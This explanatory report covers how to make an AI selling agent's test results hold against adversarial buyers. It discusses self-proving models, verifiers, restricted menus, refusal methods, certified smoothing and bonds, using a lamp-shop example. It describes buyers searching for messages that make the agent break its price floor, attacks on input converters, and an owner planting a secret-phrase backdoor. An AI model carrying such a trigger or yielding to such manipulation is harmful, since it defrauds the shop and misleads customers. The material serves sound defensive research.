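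Suppose the owner claims that there are no violations, and the rival has searched for one. The owner claims zero for every half in every round, so the rival can point to the wrong half only by knowing where a violation is. But a rival who knows of a message that gets a lamp for $30 can show it to the café, which runs it once, so the halving procedure adds nothing. A rival who hasn't found a violation can't contradict the owner, even if one exists.

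The rival's silence therefore means that it searched and found no violation, and the café should weigh that silence by the rival's search budget and its past success at finding planted violations. If the owner has trained the agent to obey a secret phrase, the owner is the only prover who knows about the violation, and the owner denies it.

A rival shop can still help the café, because it gains by exposing a weakness that a buyer might keep quiet about, especially if the owner has put down a deposit that goes to the first person who shows a violation. Canetti and colleagues mention that a related protocol for checking computations is already in commercial use. It rewards competing agents so that telling the truth is worthwhile for them.

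### Answers that come with their own proof

A prover can prove that one particular answer is right, rather than proving something about the whole policy. Amit and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but Bob can't tell from this whether 42 is right. He would be better off if the model could also prove to a simple checking program that it is. Amit and colleagues call such a model self-proving.

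They tested their training methods on a simple arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It suits the purpose because a right answer has a short proof. For 240 and 46, a model could give the answer 2 along with the numbers −9 and 47. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that

(−9 × 240) + (47 × 46) = 2

Any number that divides both 240 and 46 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor is greater than 2. A model that wrongly answered 1 couldn't supply such a proof, because every sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even. The verifier needs only a few multiplications and no information about how the model found the answer.

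Soundness holds for every input and every model, so even if an opponent chooses the question, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most the small soundness error. But the model's ability to produce a proof is guaranteed only on average, for questions from a stated distribution. If a model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and the soundness error is 1%, at least 89% of its answers are right. The verifier rejects on the other 10% of questions, so the user knows not to rely on those answers.

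Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own exchanges and learns from those the verifier accepts. The second method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so they suggest starting with transcript learning. They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of the second method.

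### What a proof of compliance requires

For a selling agent, the answer is an action, and the claim to be proved is that the action keeps the commitment. The shop could send every order through a verifier and complete only those that pass. Whatever message a buyer chose, the worst they could achieve would be an order that the verifier rejects. The shop might then lose a sale, but it wouldn't sell below the price floor.

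Such a verifier needs an exact definition of compliance. For the price floor, a prover would add nothing, because the verifier can check from the order itself that the payment, minus all vouchers, gifts and refunds, comes to at least $40 per lamp.

The verifier also needs complete records, including any refunds the agent promises by email. Suppose the shop has promised to charge the café no more than any other customer has paid this year. The agent could prove compliance by pointing to the cheapest sale in the ledger, but only if nobody can leave a sale out of it.

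Some commitments involve more than a single action. For example, whether the agent treats customers alike depends on what it would have done if another person had made the same offer. The agent could attach its decisions for the same message under ten other names, and the verifier could rerun the disclosed policy to confirm them. This would prove equal treatment only across those names. A promise never to hint at a secret minimum price is even harder to check, because nobody has an exact definition of a hint.

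The soundness error also has to be small enough that a buyer who keeps trying is unlikely to succeed. Running the proof twice independently for each order lowers an error of one in 1,000 to one in a million.

Blocking unproved actions doesn't help with a commitment to act. If the shop has promised to sell to anyone who offers $40, an agent that fails to produce a proof for a valid order breaks that promise. Keeping the promise then depends on the agent's ability to prove its answers, which holds only on average.

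Where nobody can write an exact definition, researchers have tried training the verifier as well as the prover. Amit and colleagues mention several studies of these prover–verifier games. Hammond and Adam-Day examined versions with several provers and versions with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Kirchner and colleagues used the games to make language models' answers easier for people to follow. Amit and colleagues instead use hand-written verifiers, so that a person can prove how rarely the verifier accepts a false claim. If the verifier is trained, testers have to estimate this rate from examples, and a buyer can search for a message that misleads the verifier, just as they would for one that misleads the agent.

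## What restrictions make test results hold for every situation?

The buyer's advantage comes from choosing the situation, so the shop can make its test results more reliable by giving the buyer less choice. It can limit what reaches the policy, let someone else pick the situation, refuse offers unlike those it has tested, or keep the stakes too low to justify an attack.

### Small menus

Suppose buyers can only pick from a form with 10,000 possible offers below $40, and the chosen offer is the policy's only input. A tester can then run each offer repeatedly until its acceptance probability is known to be low.

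If an offer's acceptance probability is above 0.1%, the chance of *n* clean runs is less than (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−0.001*n*). For all 10,000 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the tester can allow each offer a 0.05/10,000 chance of passing wrongly. This gives

*n* = ln(10,000/0.05)/0.001 ≈ 12,200

clean runs per offer, or about 122 million in all. The result is a uniform guarantee for the whole menu.

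The number of runs per offer grows slowly with the size of the menu, so the total number of runs grows slightly faster than the menu. The table assumes the same limit and confidence, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a price of one cent per run.

| What the policy sees | Situations | Clean runs for each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole-dollar price from $1 to $39 | 39 | 6,700 | $2,600 |
| One of 10,000 offers | 10,000 | 12,200 | $1.2 million |
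| The same, plus one free word | 100 million | 21,400 | $21 billion |
| The same, plus a ten-word note | 10⁴⁴ | 104,000 | Impossible |

Conversation history, like free text, increases the number of situations to test. If the policy remembers one earlier offer from the menu, there are again 100 million situations. The shop therefore has to reset the agent after every offer. Anything else the agent reads, such as the date or the stock list, must stay fixed or count as part of the menu.

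Most of the cost comes from the policy's randomness. If the shop makes the agent always choose its most likely reply, one run per offer is enough, and the tester can check 10,000 offers for $100. White-box access can save as much if the tester can calculate the acceptance probability directly.

A menu prevents customers from explaining an unusual request, and it removes much of the reason for using a language model. The guarantee also applies to each attempt separately, so the shop needs to limit the number of attempts or charge for them.

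### Standard forms

The shop can let customers write freely if a converter turns each message into a standard form before it reaches the policy. "Forty-five dollars for one, please" and a sad story ending in an offer of $45 both become "one lamp, $45, no extras". The policy then needs testing only on the forms, and rewording an offer can't change the policy's decision as long as the converter produces the same form.

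But the buyer can now attack the converter. If the converter is a language model, it has as many possible inputs as the original agent did, and the buyer can look for a message that makes it record $45 for an offer of $35. The shop can make this attack useless by having the buyer confirm the form and then charging the price on it. Confirmation doesn't help with fields that describe facts, such as whether the buyer is a charity, so someone other than the buyer has to verify those.

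The policy can also allow for a limited number of conversion errors. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies agents that act on records returned by software tools, for example by approving a transaction with a low risk score. Its safeguard approves an action only if the action would be safe under every version of the record that could plausibly be correct. The safeguard reads only the record and the proposed action, so persuasive text around them can't directly change its verdict.

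The safeguard has to account for combinations of errors. Suppose the lamp shop's converter may overstate the price by up to $2 and may also overlook a $5 voucher. A form that shows $46 and no voucher passes if each error is checked separately, because the shop would still get $44 or $41. If both errors occur, it gets $39. Delattre and colleagues proved that separate checks can miss such cases in general. Their method therefore lists every plausible error in the categories, then checks the full range of numerical errors for each. In their settings, one category error produced only eight to 18 versions of a record to check.

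With this protection, the shop loses some good deals, since it must refuse any form showing less than $47 even when the form is accurate. The protection also covers only errors of the expected size. It doesn't protect against a buyer who can forge a whole record, so the shop still has to trust the software that builds the records.

### Letting a neutral party choose

When a situation doesn't fit on a form, a neutral party can draw the situation from the test distribution *D*, so that the violation rate measured in testing applies again. In the earlier example, where the agent always accepts 1,000 of a million low offers, a buyer whose offer is drawn at random succeeds only one time in 1,000.

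This works only if the deal doesn't depend on the buyer making the choice. Suppose the shop also buys used lamps for $20 each. An agent judges their condition from photos, and the shop has committed it to buying no broken ones. A seller could photograph a broken lamp from many angles until it looks intact. If a depot photographs each lamp from a random angle instead, sellers no longer control the angle or the lighting. But they still choose which lamp to bring, and some cracks may be hard to see from any angle. The tester therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of damage, or evidence about the mix of lamps that sellers will bring.

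The draw also has to be final, because a seller who can ask for ten new photos gets up to ten times the chance of success. A depot employee who takes bribes can pick the angle for the seller, so the parties need a way to check that the choice was random. This procedure requires customers to travel to the depot and wait.

### Refusing unfamiliar situations

If sellers have to take their own photos, the agent can refuse photos that its training gives it no good basis for judging. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a method of this kind works even if an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model chooses the inputs. For the used lamps, it would run as follows:

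1. Train a rule on *n* labelled photos from ordinary sellers.
2. Collect a batch of *n* new photos without labels. An adversary may have replaced any number of them.
3. Look for another rule of the same type that agrees with the trained rule on every training photo but disagrees with it on more than a share *ε* of the new batch, leaving out photos already refused.
4. Refuse every photo on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 3. Stop when no such rule exists.

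The proof assumes that some rule of this type is always correct. Suppose the trained rule were still wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of the batch when the procedure stopped. The correct rule would then agree with it on all the training photos and disagree on more than *ε* of the batch, so step 3 would have found the correct rule and the procedure would have continued. The procedure never refuses a training photo, so it rarely refuses new photos from the same source.

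Fewer errors mean more refusals. If *d* is the VC dimension of the rules, the share of ordinary photos refused is at most

(1/*n*) × [(2*d*/*ε*) × log₂(2*n*) + log₂(1/*δ*)]

with probability 1 − *δ*. The table applies this formula to rules with a VC dimension of 10 and a million photos in each set.

| Wrong decisions, as a share of the batch | Ordinary photos refused, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
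| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 42% |

These figures are for very simple rules. For rules with a VC dimension of one million, holding both shares to 1% would take about 800 billion photos in each set. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some types of rule, no method can work with substantially fewer.

The guarantee limits the total number of wrong decisions, not the probability of a wrong decision on each photo. With *ε* = 1%, the agent could still buy broken lamps based on up to 10,000 of a million photos, and a seller who sends a single misleading photo may succeed. But if the trick spreads online and sellers send 50,000 copies of that photo, they can't all succeed, however the copies differ.

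This protection requires a batch, because an agent that judges each photo as it arrives can't tell that thousands of others look suspiciously similar. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified example of each of eight letters, made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each, and mixed the copies with ordinary letters. An existing model that could decline to answer had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the test set with the copies. A simple version of their own method, which refuses inputs that look typical of the new batch but not of the training data, made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. A shop could use such a method by accepting lamps provisionally during the day and confirming the purchases at night.

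Honest people who differ from earlier customers may face more refusals. If sellers in a new town own lamps unlike those in the training photos, the method may refuse most of these sellers, and the limit in the table doesn't apply because their photos come from a different distribution. Also, if the shop has promised to buy every intact lamp, refusing an intact one breaks that promise.

Later work has examined when such methods can run efficiently. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a method that either rejects the whole batch or returns a model with a guaranteed low error rate. Early versions could reject a batch over a tiny change, which would make them useless during seasonal changes such as Christmas, so *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) requires the method to accept moderate changes. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning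 with Distribution Shift* (2026), the user chooses a number *R*. The filter refuses at most about 1/*R* of ordinary inputs, and the error rate from training can grow by a factor of *R* on the new inputs it accepts. With *R* = 100, it refuses at most about 1% of ordinary photos, and an error rate of 0.01% can become 1%, plus some smaller terms. *R* therefore serves the same purpose as *κ*, but the filter enforces the limit.

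Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient method for rejecting whole batches yields an efficient method for choosing which inputs to refuse, if the first method works for every training distribution. Both tasks are therefore hard even for rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For these rules, the difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the right answer on inputs of its choice, as a shop can if it has an expert who will label any photo.

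An agent that acts over many steps can stop partway instead of refusing at the start. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, train a policy on records of an expert, then compare it at each step with a few other policies that fit the same records. The agent stops as soon as one of those other policies would act differently. Applying the earlier refusal method separately at each step can multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, which is 400 times as much for 20 steps. The new method avoids this increase, but it needs records of what the expert encounters in the new setting, and a buyer who changes tactics afterwards creates another new setting.

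### Certifying a neighbourhood

A tester can also turn the result for one situation into a guarantee for everything close to it. Randomised smoothing does this by running a model on many noisy copies of an input and taking a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary can then move an image without changing the result. With two possible answers, noise of standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of copies voting for the winner, the safe distance is

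*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. If 90% of the copies vote "broken", no change smaller than 1.28*σ* can overturn the majority. At 99%, the distance is 2.33*σ*. The formula holds for any model because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small move can shift only a limited share of them across any boundary.

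Certifying a large distance takes many runs because the tester has to estimate *p* from a sample. Even if every copy gives the same answer, certifying 4*σ* with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 runs. More noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of photos, and within 3.0 for only 12%. The model tuned for the larger distance also had lower ordinary accuracy, 44% instead of 67%. A distance of 1.0 allows a change of 8 points, on a scale of 255, to each of 1,000 pixels, whereas a new photo from another angle can change nearly every pixel by more. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the shop has to use the vote in real deals too.

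Text has no direct equivalent of this noise, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls finding a suitable way to generate noisy prompts an open problem. One partial solution is to delete words at random. Suppose the agent decides by a vote over many copies of a message, each with 90% of its words deleted, and at least 90% of the copies lead to a refusal. The price stays in a separate field. If a buyer replaces *r* words, all the replaced words disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^*r*, and such copies are the same as before. The share voting to refuse is therefore at least

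90% − (1 − 0.9^*r*)

This is 56% for four replaced words and 49% for five, so no choice of four words can overturn the refusal.

The same vote weakens planted exceptions. A secret four-word phrase survives intact in only one copy in 10,000, too few to win the vote. But if a single word triggers the exception, a buyer can write it 20 times, and at least one survives in 88% of the copies. Deleting so many words also means the agent must decide based on about five words of a fifty-word message.

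*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which tend to be easier to recognise from fragments. In tasks such as detecting spam, it covered over 50% more changes on average than earlier methods, with little or no loss of accuracy. Each certificate took 4,000 runs, which at one cent per run would cost $40 per message, as much as the lamp. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce the cost for large language models by clustering.

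Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting changed words is only a substitute for comparing meanings. The guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who rewrites the whole message, even if the meaning stays the same. Some guarantees also depend on assumptions about the attack. The original guarantee for a defence called SmoothLLM assumed that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and didn't reach zero. Their replacement guarantee uses measured success rates, so it depends on which attacks the tester has tried.

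Long conversations weaken these guarantees further. If each turn has a certified 95% probability of being safe, multiplying across turns guarantees only 60% for ten turns and 36% for 20. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) get a stronger guarantee by grouping similar conversation states. In one of their examples, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%. They also prove that, in general, the decline can't be avoided without some such structure. Their formal guarantee covers only changes of a few characters per message.

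### Limiting the stakes

Where violations remain possible, the shop can still make them unprofitable. After the menu tests, a buyer's chance of success is at most 0.1% per attempt. If a program can send an offer for 0.2 cents, trying stops paying once the gain is capped at $2. The gain on a $30 lamp is $10, so the shop needs another measure, such as a deposit that the buyer loses when the agent refuses an offer. With chance *q*, gain *G*, cost *c* and deposit *f*, trying doesn't pay if

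*q* × *G* ≤ *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

A one-cent deposit is enough for the lamp, but the deposit has to be about $2 for a car on which a violation is worth $2,000. Honest customers lose the same deposit when the agent refuses them.

This kind of deposit doesn't deter a buyer whose message always works, so the shop has to keep the total gain from such a message below the cost of finding it. If the search costs $200 and each use gains the buyer $8, as in the earlier example, the shop can safely sell at most 24 lamps before replacing the policy. To sell 1,000, it has to keep the net gain per lamp below 20 cents. The limit must apply to all buyers together, because they can share the message, and it must fall as searching gets cheaper. For the car, a single success would repay the search ten times over, so a person should approve the sale.

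A bond works better when the violation is discovered later. Suppose a seller gets $20 for a broken lamp and the shop notices the damage half the time when it unpacks the lamps. A deposit of $40, which the seller loses if the shop finds damage, removes the expected profit. If the shop always notices, $20 is enough. The deposit ties up honest sellers' money, and they risk losing it if a lamp breaks on the way to the shop.

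The café can demand a bond from the shop as well. The earlier penalty of $500 for each secret sale found was based on a 1% inspection rate and a gain of $5 per secret sale. The shop may not have enough money to pay many such penalties, so the café might instead hold a single bond that the shop loses if any secret sale turns up. If the café inspects the records only after *N* sales, all of which could be secret, the bond must be at least

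$5 × *N*/(1 − 0.99^*N*)

| Sales before the inspection | Smallest bond that deters the shop |
|---|---|
| 1 | $500 |
| 100 | $790 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 |

The café can require a much smaller bond if it instead checks its random 1% of sales as they happen and ends the arrangement at the first secret sale it finds. A $500 bond is then enough for any number of sales.

These calculations include only the money at stake in the deal. A rival that wants to embarrass the shop may pay $200 to get one lamp for $30, and a buyer with many accounts can evade a per-customer limit. Caps and bonds also can't undo harm that money doesn't repair, such as the release of a customer's medical records.
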